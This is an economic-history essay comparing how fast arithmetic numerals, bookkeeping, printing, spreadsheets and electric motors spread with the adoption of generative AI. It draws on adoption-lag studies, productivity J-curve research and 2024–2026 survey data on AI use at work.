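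Printed books taught arithmetic and bookkeeping to people who had no teacher nearby. Only a single leaf survives of the earliest known English arithmetic manual, from 1526, and it describes the book as a translation from French. John Mellis first learned arithmetic from Robert Recorde's printed textbook, then went to a school and became a teacher. In 1582 he published a new edition of Recorde with a section on bookkeeping, and in 1588 he revised an older accounting manual. Printers in England produced at least seventy editions of basic accounting books between about 1540 and 1700, according to *Set Them to the Cyphering Schoole* (Otis, 2017).

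Printing does not fit neatly into this sequence. It spread across Europe while the numerals were still rare in the north, and printers relied on existing readers and the manuscript trade, owing little to numerals or bookkeeping. The spreadsheet arrived when people were far richer and news travelled much faster, so prior learning can explain only some of its speed.

### Sixty-five years or twelve hundred

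To say how long the numerals took to come into general use in England, a historian has to choose a start date and an end date, and both are uncertain.

Probate inventories, the lists of goods drawn up after a death, give the best evidence for when the switch to digits ended, because ordinary local people wrote them in large numbers over a long period. FACHRS's *The Arithmeticke Project*, a study by a British society of family and community historians, used inventories and wills from 1540 to 1700. It grew out of work by Peter Wardley, who found that writers in Bristol and the small parish of Clee moved gradually from Roman numerals to digits between 1585 and 1650. Many other communities changed at about the same time, but Roman numerals were still dominant in some areas in 1700. History Today's *A Brief History of English Numeracy* also puts the end later, with digits still becoming dominant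 around 1700.

| Counting from | To 1650 | To 1700 |
|---|---|---|
| Invention in India, about 450 | 1,200 years | 1,250 years |
| Fibonacci's book, 1202 | 448 years | 498 years |
| First known English manual, 1526 | 124 years | 174 years |
| Recorde's textbook, 1543 | 107 years | 157 years |

Danna says the digits probably originated in India in the fifth century, but if the system was complete only in the seventh, the span in the top row is about two hundred years shorter. In Bristol and Clee, the change took only 65 years. The time to adoption can therefore be anything from 65 years to more than a thousand, depending on whether we measure the numerals' spread across the world or the change in one English parish.

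Even a single document can be hard to classify as evidence for one numeral system or the other. *Humphrey Walcot's grocery bill*, from the Folger Shakespeare Library, describes a seventeenth-century bill written in Roman numerals with a Hindu-Arabic zero among them.

The time the other tools took to spread also depends on where the count starts and ends. Spreadsheets took about ten years to become standard office software counting from VisiCalc in 1979, or about twenty-five counting from Mattessich's mainframe programs of 1964. England got its first press 26 years after Gutenberg began printing, but more than 400 years after Bi Sheng made movable type in China. Measuring the spread of reading instead of presses would add centuries, because many English people still couldn't write their names in 1840.

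The spreadsheet spread faster than the numerals by any of these measures, since its longest lag is 25 years and their shortest is 65. Printing is harder to rank because it was quicker than the numerals if measured from Gutenberg to the first English press, but if measured from Bi Sheng it took about as long as the numerals took from Fibonacci to general use.

### Tools that nobody adopted

All four tools eventually succeeded. A comparison that includes only successes makes everyone who declined a new tool look slow, although many new tools are not worth adopting.

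Suppose a merchant hears of ten new methods. Each costs 10 florins to try, and only one will save him money, 50 florins in total. He would spend 100 florins trying them all, so he does better to wait until his neighbours have found out which one works. Historians will later ask why he took so long to adopt that method, but they are unlikely to study the nine he was right to ignore.

Failed tools also leave little evidence. People have devised more than a hundred ways of writing numbers over the past five thousand years, according to Rosa and Orey's (2022) *Book Review* of Chrisomalis's *Reckonings*. Sequoyah, famous for creating a writing system for the Cherokee language in the early nineteenth century, also designed numerals. They never came into common use, and so few examples survive that most histories of number systems leave them out. The Cherokee did adopt his writing system, so general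 resistance to new things can't explain why they didn't adopt his numerals.

Tools that are still spreading slowly are also missing from the four cases, because nobody yet knows whether they will succeed. Leaving them out makes the usual delay look shorter than it is, and leaving out the failures makes eventual adoption look too certain.

### Who thought the digits were better?

Historians who ask why people took so long to adopt a superior tool assume that people at the time could see it was superior. In her book *By the Numbers* (2024), Jessica Otis argues that early modern English people did not see Arabic numerals as superior. Danna's 2025 review quotes her view that the change was "neither immediately nor universally believed to be a significant improvement". People chose between several methods depending on the job.

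One job was to make a record that nobody could alter. Otis ranks tally sticks (notched pieces of wood that recorded debts) as the most secure, followed by numbers written out in words, then Roman numerals, and finally digits. Durham doubts that digits were easier to forge than Roman numerals. The Exchequer kept using tallies until the beginning of the nineteenth century.

Danna mainly criticises Otis for concentrating on addition and subtraction and saying little about exchange, interest or fractions, the calculations in which the digits helped most. Both historians could be right, since the digits were plainly better for an exchange dealer but not obviously better for someone listing a dead neighbour's furniture.

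Confident claims that Arabic numerals were superior came late. In 1701 the Scottish writer John Arbuthnot declared that going back to Roman numerals would ruin trade. He was probably right about the merchants of his day, most of whom had grown up with Arabic numerals, but that is weak evidence about whether a clerk in 1450 should have switched to them.

### Literacy, trade and population

Other things changed while the tools were spreading. Otis argued in her 2017 article that continental trade gave English people a reason to learn the digits, while textbooks in English and rising literacy made learning them possible. Danna asks whether arithmetic spread because of economic change or helped cause it. We can't yet tell from the evidence, because literacy, trade and arithmetic all grew in the same towns over the same decades.

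Population matters as well. Danna found that Italians produced slightly fewer arithmetic manuals in the second half of the fourteenth century. Interest may have fallen, but the Black Death had also killed a large share of the pupils. The decline may also not be real, because cataloguers often give undated manuscripts a round date such as 1350, which would inflate the count for the years before it.

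Comparisons between similar people help separate these causes. John Wallis, later one of England's leading mathematicians, first learned practical arithmetic in 1631 from the textbooks of a brother who was training for trade. Wallis was headed for university, and when he got to Cambridge he thought that hardly any of the 200 or so students in his college knew more mathematics than he did. Since the two were brothers and could both read, the difference probably lay in the work each was preparing for. This supports the idea that people learned arithmetic when their work called for it. But this is only one family, and Wallis exaggerated in his autobiography.

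### What four cases can and cannot give

One case can show that a kind of friction is real, and one counterexample is enough to disprove a general rule. Double entry spread slowly even though it was cheap and anyone could adopt it alone, so tools like that don't always spread quickly. Printing became common in Europe despite secrecy and expensive equipment, so those barriers don't always keep a tool rare.

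The frictions in the table also broadly match those economists have found across many more technologies. Fink and colleagues group them under the tool itself (its price, complexity and the infrastructure it needs), how fast information travels, users' ability to understand and adapt the tool, and public policy. The main item on their list that the four cases hardly test is large networks, such as electricity grids.

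We cannot predict from these four cases how many years a new tool will take to spread. Suppose the lags were 300 years for numerals, 450 for bookkeeping, 50 for printing in Europe and 10 for spreadsheets. Averaging their logarithms, which stops the largest figures from dominating, gives a typical lag of about 90 years. If a fifth tool comes from the same population and the logarithms follow a bell curve, the standard formula for predicting one more observation gives a 50 percent chance that its lag will fall between about 20 and 400 years. The 95 percent range runs from two months to 46,000 years.

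## Have adoption lags shortened since 1800?

Economists have compared dozens of technologies across more than a hundred countries, which helps here because four cases are too few to show whether tools now spread faster. New tools reach most countries much sooner than they did two centuries ago, and American households take up new goods faster than they did in 1900. There is little evidence, though, that firms have become quicker at reorganising their work around a new tool, and electric motors brought most of their gains when firms did this.

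### Reading an arrival date from a curve

Few countries recorded when someone first used a telegraph or a lorry, but many recorded quantities, such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of cars. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used such records to estimate when 15 technologies arrived in 166 countries.

They treated a technology as a series of improved versions, each of which adds something to output. The second version adds a lot to the first, while the fiftieth adds little to the forty-nine before it. Use therefore grows fast just after a technology arrives and more slowly later, so the growth rate shows roughly how long ago it arrived. In its simplest form the relationship is:

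log of use = constant + ln(years since arrival)

Use then grows each year by 1 divided by the number of years since the technology arrived. If a country's use is growing by 10 percent a year, the technology arrived about ten years ago, and if by 2 percent, about fifty. The full equation also allows for national income and for a steady trend as the technology improves. Comin and Hobijn estimated the trend and the sharpness of the bend from American data, which they trusted most, and assumed that both were the same everywhere.

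Comin and Hobijn used the bends in each country's tonnage curve to estimate when steam and motor ships arrived there. Measured from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the estimated lags were 25 years for the United States (1813), 80 for Argentina (1868), 113 for Japan (1901) and 171 for Nigeria (1959). Japan's curve was higher than Argentina's even though the ships reached Japan later, because the height of a curve reflects how heavily a country uses a technology, not when it arrived.

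*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) uses the height of the adoption curve, after allowing for income, to measure how intensively a country uses a technology. Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, the average adoption lag was 42 years, and the average country used a technology 47 percent as intensively as Western countries did. Comin and Hobijn estimated an average lag of 47 years in an earlier version of their paper and 45 years in the published version (2010).

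These arrival dates are inferences, and anything else that bends a curve can distort them. The equation fits Japanese shipping badly, for example, because the Second World War destroyed most of the merchant fleet. Comin and Hobijn could use only 836 of their 1,278 estimates. Most of the others implied that a technology arrived more than ten years before it was invented. Often the records were too noisy or began long after arrival, when the curve had already flattened. In some African countries, growth in use sped up instead of slowing after decolonisation or a civil war. The assumption that the bend is equally sharp everywhere held up better. When Comin and Mestieri let the sharpness vary, they could not reject a common value in 94 percent of cases.

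### Eight years or less than two?

Fink and colleagues applied the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks, renewable energy and electric cars to the older list. The average lag was 41 years. On its own, the technology accounted for 58 percent of the variation in lags, while the country accounted for 28 percent. But African countries got most technologies at least ten years after the world average.

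Comin and Hobijn had found that lags fell by 4.3 years for each decade by which a technology was newer. The slope was almost the same before and after 1950, so the shortening began long before digital technology. But lags can't keep falling by a fixed number of years. Railways, which date from 1825, took about 75 years to arrive, and from there a steady fall of 4.3 years a decade would reach zero around 2000. Fink and colleagues instead estimated a percentage fall:

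ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

The lag halves every 62 years on this line. For a tool invented in 2022, the last bracket is 202, so ln(lag) is 4.350 − 2.24 = 2.11, and the lag is about 8 years. Comin and Mestieri's line, fitted to an older list of technologies, also gives about 8 years.

Fink and colleagues also fitted a line to technologies invented after 1990:

ln(lag) = 11.96 − 0.0570 × (year of invention − 1820)

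Here the lag halves every 12 years. For 2022, ln(lag) is 11.96 − 11.51, or 0.45, which gives a lag of about 1.6 years.

Neither forecast is reliable. The table compares the average lags that Fink and colleagues estimated with the lags on their line for all periods. The line predicts typical rather than average lags, so small differences don't matter.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag, years | Lag on the line, years |
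|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 | 122 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 18 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 14 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 13 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 10 |

The line fits spindles and personal computers well, but it is wrong by a factor of two to five for the internet, 4G, solar power and electric cars. Errors of that size would widen the 8-year forecast to a range of about 2 to 25 years. Electric cars spread slowly partly because they needed charging stations and stronger power grids, whereas the internet could use existing telephone lines.

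The line for recent technologies has worse problems. It is based only on 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, which Fink and colleagues measured by the number of people living within range of a signal, whether or not they used it. A new mast can bring thousands of people within range, so the figures describe what a few companies built, and people may have started using the networks much later.

The choice of starting date also makes the networks look fast. Fink and colleagues measured the lag for mobile networks from their commercial launch, but for solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs and for electric cars from a General Motors prototype, so years of development before launch lengthen the lag for solar power and electric cars but not for 4G.

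Recent lags also look shorter because late adopters are not yet counted. The network data end in 2023, so the longest observable lag for 4G is 14 years, and a country that gets it in 2030 is missing from the average. Countries had two centuries to adopt spindles and still be counted.

Fink and colleagues discarded 958 of their 2,233 estimates (43 percent) as implausible or too imprecise, including 61 percent of those for mobile networks. The 2G figures begin in 2000, nine years after the first launch, so in many countries they probably start after the bend in the adoption curve. The post-1990 line also leaves out eight more estimates, apparently because they put arrival at or before launch, and a lag of zero or less has no logarithm. This omission works in the opposite direction, since it removes the fastest arrivals.

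Both forecasts overestimated ChatGPT's arrival lag, which was almost zero. But ChatGPT is a single tool that anyone with an internet connection could open, so we can't infer from it how soon a tool that needs new equipment would arrive.

### Later technologies, thinner use

Arrival lags shortened, but depth of use did not improve with them. Fink and colleagues put average use in developing economies at 53 percent of the level in advanced ones, but that average seems to include the advanced economies themselves, at 100 percent. When they separated the two groups, the figure for developing economies was about 44 percent.

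Comin and Mestieri found that the gap in use between Western and non-Western countries was wider for newer technologies. For each year later that a technology was invented, non-Western countries' use relative to the West was about 0.5 percent lower, which adds up to roughly 40 percent over a century. The ratio of average Western to non-Western income rose from 1.9 in 1820 to 7.2 in 2000. In their model, differences in when technologies arrived and how heavily they were used together produce about three-quarters of that increase. Late arrival explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and lighter use explains the divergence in the twentieth.

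Fink and colleagues found that, for technologies invented after 1990, the gap between developing and developed economies was narrowing, and that developing economies were 35 percent ahead on 4G. This finding depends on mobile networks and their coverage, which doesn't measure how much people do with their phones, so it is weak evidence that intensive use now comes sooner.

### Seventy percent of American homes

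None of these studies measured spread time, the time adoption takes to rise from a tenth to nine tenths. The closest long-run evidence comes from American homes. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, used a chart by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig of the share of households with electricity, telephones, microwave ovens and other goods. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70 percent of homes, and the telephone about six. A trend line fitted to the data shows the time to reach 70 percent falling from about 40 years around 1900 to about 17 around 2000.

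The time goods took to reach the first 10 percent of homes did not fall, but later goods spread much faster after that. Extending the trend lines to 2022 gives about 8 years to reach 10 percent of homes and 13 to reach 70 percent. If the first 10 percent always took about 8 years, the climb from 10 to 70 percent shortened from roughly 32 years to 9.

The chart probably exaggerates the change. Epoch AI included only goods that had reached 70 percent by the time the data ended in 2005, which excluded the internet. A good introduced in 1900 could take a century to reach 70 percent and still be included, but one introduced in 1985 had to reach it within twenty years. Epoch AI acknowledged this selection bias but judged that it did not substantially change the result.

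According to Fink and colleagues, a separate study by Christophe Van den Bulte found a similar trend in 31 electrical goods that Americans began buying between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the century, a new product could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation. By the 1980s that time had roughly halved. He attributed the change partly to higher incomes, low unemployment and the growth of cities, so a tool launched in a poor country or during a recession might not spread as quickly.

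### A motor in the basement

A household can plug in a refrigerator and get its full benefit the same day. Factories could not do that with electric motors.

In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that owners had to arrange the machines in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were working, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

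Electric motors reached factories quickly. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably used it to drive machinery the following year. But owners at first put motors where their steam engines had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the new motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts.

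By the mid to late 1890s, some manufacturers were trying a separate motor and short shaft for each group of machines. In the 1920s factories began to give every machine its own motor. This let them place machines in the order of the work, run only the ones they needed, and build lighter, more spacious workshops, as the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes.

Around 1900, steam engines supplied about 80 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. By 1929, about 45 years after their first use, electric motors supplied 78 percent. Devine reports that output per hour worked in American manufacturing rose by 12 percent between 1909 and 1919 and by 72 percent in the next ten years. Output per unit of capital, which had fallen for forty years, now began to rise.

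Paul David, the economic historian who studied the reaper, made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a passage quoted by the blog post *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT*, he blamed it largely on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Suppose a steam-powered mill costs $10,000 a year to run, while an electric mill would cost $7,000 to run plus $5,000 a year for a new building and equipment. An owner who has already paid for the steam mill would lose $2,000 a year by switching. Someone building a first mill has to pay for these either way, so if both kinds cost the same to build, the electric one saves $3,000 a year. Most factory owners therefore had good reason to wait until their old plants wore out.

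David's account fits the timing, but the evidence linking factory redesign to higher productivity is mostly national. According to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), individual factories are hard to compare because the manuscript records of the Census of Manufactures were destroyed. The study instead uses state reports on North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), David and Wright also credited the new kind of factory with the productivity surge after the First World War, though they did not think technology alone explained it.

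Horsepower figures don't distinguish motors that turned old shafts from motors built into machines. As with double-entry bookkeeping, adoption spread much faster than full use.

### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can make a useful tool look like a failure while firms are reorganising to use it. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a day. Their firm buys computers and assigns 10 of the workers to redesign how everyone works, so output falls to 90. Statisticians record a 10 percent fall in productivity because they count the hours spent on the redesign but don't count the redesign as output. When it is finished, the 10 workers return to production and all 100 together make 115 units a day. The statistics show a 28 percent rise, from 90 to 115, although the real improvement was 15 percent, from 100 to 115.

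In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) named the effect after the shape of measured productivity, which dips below its true path and later climbs above it. They estimated the unmeasured investment that accompanied American research, software and computer hardware. Including it raised total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) to 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. Most of the increase came from software, and the effect of AI was still small.

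Nobody observes this missing investment directly, so the size of the correction depends on how much of it the model assigns to each dollar of software. A dip in productivity also doesn't guarantee a later rise, because a firm that wastes a year reorganising around a useless tool has the same dip. Economists can't tell the two cases apart until the gains arrive or fail to arrive.

The correction was still growing in 2017, more than forty years after the first personal computers. The productivity surge of the 1920s came about forty years after factories first used electric motors. The comparison is loose, since software keeps improving and firms may never finish adapting to it. But it provides no evidence that firms now reorganise around a new tool faster than they did a century ago.

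## How fast and how deeply is AI being adopted?

By mid-2026 about three in five Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or other material on request. AI arrived almost everywhere at once and has gained users faster than the personal computer did, reaching that share less than four years after ChatGPT's release. But American workers used it for only 5 or 6 percent of their working hours, and most economists could find little effect on productivity.

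### Days to arrive

ChatGPT reached almost every country within days, and improved versions reach users quickly too. Epoch AI studied paid use of Anthropic's models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and found that nearly all of it moved to the newest model within two months.

Most people don't get the best models that quickly, because they use free versions. About 6 million of ChatGPT's 110 million users paid in January 2024, and 20 million of 500 million did in April 2025, so the paying share fell from 5.5 to 4 percent. The free versions were usually well behind the best models or allowed only limited use of them.

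The remaining gaps between countries are mostly in how many firms and people use AI. *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab monitor that combines several surveys, includes answers from senior executives in seven countries between May and July 2026. American firms reported the highest adoption and firms in Mexico and South Africa the lowest, though the executives expected the gaps to narrow. Mexico and South Africa are also the poorest of the seven, which fits economists' finding that developing economies made less use of most earlier technologies. Income can't be the whole explanation, because European countries are also behind the United States, a gap discussed in a Brookings podcast on a paper called "Mind the Gap".

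### The questions from 1984

The best evidence on the spread of generative AI comes from a survey designed for comparison with the personal computer. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) reused questions that the US government asked workers in 1984, including "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" They defined generative AI, gave a few examples, and then asked the same question about it.

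Each round covers about 5,000 adults, who answer online for a small payment. The economists weight the answers to match the population by age, education, occupation and other characteristics. People who join online panels may still be unusually comfortable with technology, so the economists checked their results against a Pew survey that picked people by postal address and included some without internet access. In the Pew survey, 27 percent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024, compared with 29 percent in the economists' own survey some months later.

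In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 27 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In 1984, three years after IBM released its PC, 25 percent used a computer. The difference was much larger outside work, at 34 percent for AI and 5 percent for computers. The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raises the late-2024 figure for all adults from 40 to 45 percent and concludes that AI was ahead of the PC at work as well.

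| Technology | Counted from | Early share of users | Later share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 20% after 3 years | 70% after 22 years |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 20% after 2 years | 60% after 7 years |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 45% after 2 years | 62% after 3½ years |

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2026) gives the latest figure: 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. Computers did not reach 46 percent of workers until 1993, twelve years after the IBM PC. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports 62 percent for May, but it uses the same survey, so its figure is not independent confirmation.

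Growth has already slowed. The share of adults using generative AI rose from almost nothing to 45 percent in the first 21 months after ChatGPT's release, and by another 17 points, to about 62 percent, in the next 21. In August 2026 it was 60.8 percent, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The survey behind the tracker has 5,000 respondents, so a fall of about one point could easily be chance. The tracker's August figure for workers, 40.5 percent, is probably the share who had used AI in the previous week, so it may not be comparable with May's 45 percent. Elsewhere the tracker puts adoption at work at about 44 percent.

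Any estimate of the spread time still depends on a guess about what share of adults will eventually use generative AI. If that share is 70 percent, nine tenths of it is 63 percent, and the spread is nearly complete after less than four years. If it is 100 percent, use has to reach 90 percent. At the recent pace of about ten points a year, that would happen in 2029, for a spread time of about six years, or longer if growth keeps slowing. The eventual share can also rise, since people with no use for today's AI may want a more capable version.

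### Is AI spreading faster than any earlier tool?

A household that wanted a PC in 1984 had to spend thousands of dollars. Anyone with a phone or computer could try ChatGPT without buying anything, and by 2022 about 97 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access. The number of workers with computers limited the spread of spreadsheets, while ChatGPT came out after people had been buying computers for forty years.

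It may be fairer to compare ChatGPT with other free online services. Even among these it grew quickly, reaching 100 million users in about two months, while Instagram took years longer. Epoch AI names two that probably grew faster, the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads. Pokémon Go's figure counts downloads, a looser measure than monthly users. So "faster than any earlier tool" is probably too strong for apps in general, although few people would call either of them a tool for work.

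The result also depends on the starting date. AI's start could be dated to 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, an earlier language model, or to 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's models. But if AI's start is moved back to its early versions, the PC's should be too. Three home computers, including the Apple II, came out in 1977, and some economists date the PC from 1973.

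| Starting dates | Years for AI to reach 45% of workers | Years for computers to reach 46% of workers |
|---|---|---|
| First mass-market product (2022 and 1981) | 3½ | 12 |
| Earlier product (2020 and 1977) | 6 | 16 |
| Earlier still (2017 and 1973) | 9 | 20 |

AI adoption is about twice as fast even on the least favourable of these pairs. Epoch AI objects to counting from the first language models, which are decades old, because models from before about 2020 were much less useful than today's.

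These comparisons measure only how many people use each technology. The 1984 questions covered whether people used a computer but not for how long, so we can't tell whether an AI user in 2026 relies on it as much as a secretary in 1984 relied on a word processor.

### Between 18 and 78 percent

Published shares for the United States differ so much that people can find a number for almost any argument.

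| Who is counted | What counts as adoption | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 | Any use | May 2026 | 62% |
| Adults aged 18 to 64 | Use outside work | Spring 2026 | 55% |
| Workers | Any use for the job | May 2026 | 45% |
| Workers | Use for the job in the last week | Spring 2026 | 39% |
| Firms | Use in any business function | Winter 2025–26 | 18% |
| Firms, weighted by number of employees | Use in any business function | Winter 2025–26 | 32% |
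| Firms, weighted by number of employees | Senior leaders report use | November 2025 | 78% |
| Firms using one payments company | Paying for AI | September 2026 | over 50% |

The first two rows include people who use AI only at home. The second row counts everyone who uses AI outside work, even if they also use it for their jobs. That share rose from 46 to 55 percent of adults in the year to spring 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*.

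Even surveys of workers give conflicting results. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports that half of the 23,717 employees Gallup surveyed in February 2026 said they used AI in their work. A few months earlier, Pew had found only about one worker in five using AI on the job, according to Epoch AI. The Stanford monitor includes another survey, by Hartley and colleagues, in which use at work fell. Small differences in wording probably matter a lot, because many people use AI occasionally and have to decide whether that counts.

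Surveys of firms give much lower shares. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". It then widened the question to cover any business function, so part of the rise since 2025 comes from the new wording (Federal Reserve, 2026). Managers also may not know about all the AI their staff use, because an employee can decide on her own to open ChatGPT in a browser, much as the insurance executive decided to take VisiCalc home for the weekend.

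Firm size accounts for another part of the gap. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and a tenth has 110. If only the largest uses AI, 10 percent of firms have adopted it, but 55 percent of employees work for a firm that has. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of firms and have 56 percent of the jobs. TechInformed, a trade publication, uses firm size to reconcile the 18 percent and 78 percent figures.

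Firm size explains only part of that gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census Bureau paper, weights the bureau's own survey by employment and reports AI use of only 32 percent. The other 46 points must come from differences between the two surveys. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, notes that the survey behind the higher figure targets senior leaders, who may be more inclined to report AI use or may work for different kinds of firms.

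FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, based on data from Ramp, which provides companies with payment cards. That is higher than the Census figure for firms using AI, so Ramp's customers are almost certainly not typical. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that they may be early adopters. The Census figure is a better guide to the average American firm, which is small, and the worker surveys are better for judging how much of the workforce has tried AI.

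Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. In 2023 they expected adoption to grow nearly twice as fast as it did. In late 2025 just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it by the second quarter of 2026, according to a government working paper that TechInformed summarises.

### Fifty minutes a week

About a quarter of AI users use it daily at work or at home, according to the Stanford monitor. Gallup found almost the same share at work, where 13 percent of employees use AI daily and 50 percent use it at all. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 24 percent of people who used AI at work had used it every day in the previous week, and 30 percent had not used it that week.

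In the survey that copied the 1984 questions, workers also report how many days they used AI in the last week and how long they used it on those days, and they estimate how many extra hours they would have needed without it. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of all working hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, and the hours saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The tracker's figures for August 2026 are slightly lower, at 5.3 and 2.1 percent.

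In a 40-hour week, 5.3 percent is about two hours of use and 2.1 percent is about 50 minutes saved. The 50-minute average includes people who don't use AI. If only the 40 percent or so who used it that week saved any time, they saved about two hours each. In the Census Bureau's survey, the most common answer among recent users was one to two hours saved, so the two sources roughly agree. But both depend on people guessing how long work would have taken without AI, and workers may leave out the time they later spend correcting its mistakes.

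Depth also differs from task to task. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which of those they regularly did with AI. In two out of five tasks, at least a fifth of the people doing the task used AI for it. In fewer than 3 percent of tasks, more than half did. The highest share was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information. Nearly nine in ten computer research scientists used AI for something, but they used it for different parts of their jobs.

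Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for more tasks than newer users. Bick and colleagues think people make a one-time effort to learn AI and then find other uses for it. If so, use should deepen over time even if AI doesn't improve. Enthusiasts might also start earlier and use it more. But people whose jobs involved tasks well suited to AI were also more likely to use it outside work, which enthusiasm doesn't fully explain. This suggests that they learned it on the job and then began using it at home.

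In a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, Epoch AI found that one in five delegated whole pieces of work to AI.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each used records of what people type to publish a breakdown of chats by work task. Bick and colleagues compared the three breakdowns with each other and with their own survey, and found that no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The companies' software usually sorts a conversation without knowing the user's job. If a lawyer asks for help tightening a contract, the software may file it under editing, when the official list of tasks would call it drafting legal documents. The software put more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations under "edit written materials or documents", a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4 percent of workers. The records also leave out everyone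 who doesn't use the product, so they can't show what share of workers do a task with AI.

### What has it added to output?

So far the clearest effect of AI on the American economy comes from building the data centres that run it. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare what happened with a simulation in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend.

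Spending was above that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment. When a company imports a $30,000 chip, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 for the import, so American GDP doesn't change. Including the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, raises Furman's estimate of the effect to about 0.6 percent. He stresses that this is one model. He also partly assumed the share of imports, and a higher share would make the effect smaller.

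His estimate covers only the extra demand from building and from higher share prices, not anything that workers produce with AI. Furman thinks that gain is beginning to appear but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July, he thought AI might have added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019, as Feng (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an interview for the Chinese outlet Yicai. He thought some firms had become less productive while staff worked out how to use AI, as in the dip of the productivity J-curve, most had not yet used it on a large scale, and perhaps 10 percent had found large gains.

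Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve idea, is more optimistic. He thinks that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that firms are starting to benefit from their earlier investments (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

The timing is a problem for this view. American productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s, according to EIG, a think tank, but the acceleration began before ChatGPT's release, when investment in AI was still small. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also conclude that the pickup mostly reflects earlier causes and that AI's effect on productivity is small so far, though they expect it to become large. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that growth in output per worker in 2024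 and 2025 did not come from higher total factor productivity, and that his figure for 2026 was negative. AI may still have contributed in 2025 by sustaining an acceleration that something else started.

Bick, Blandin and Deming calculated in 2024 that saving 1.4 percent of working hours could raise productivity by 1.1 percent. At the same ratio, the 2.2 percent that workers reported saving in spring 2026 would raise it by about 1.7 percent, more than three times Furman's figure. Workers may overstate the time they save, or spend some of it on things that don't add to output. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work*, with measured gains smaller than the ones executives perceived.

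Official statistics can't yet show who is right. The US national accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists have to infer its effect by comparing industries that use it more with those that use it less (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*).

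## Is AI's limited economic effect due to slow adoption or to what AI cannot yet do?

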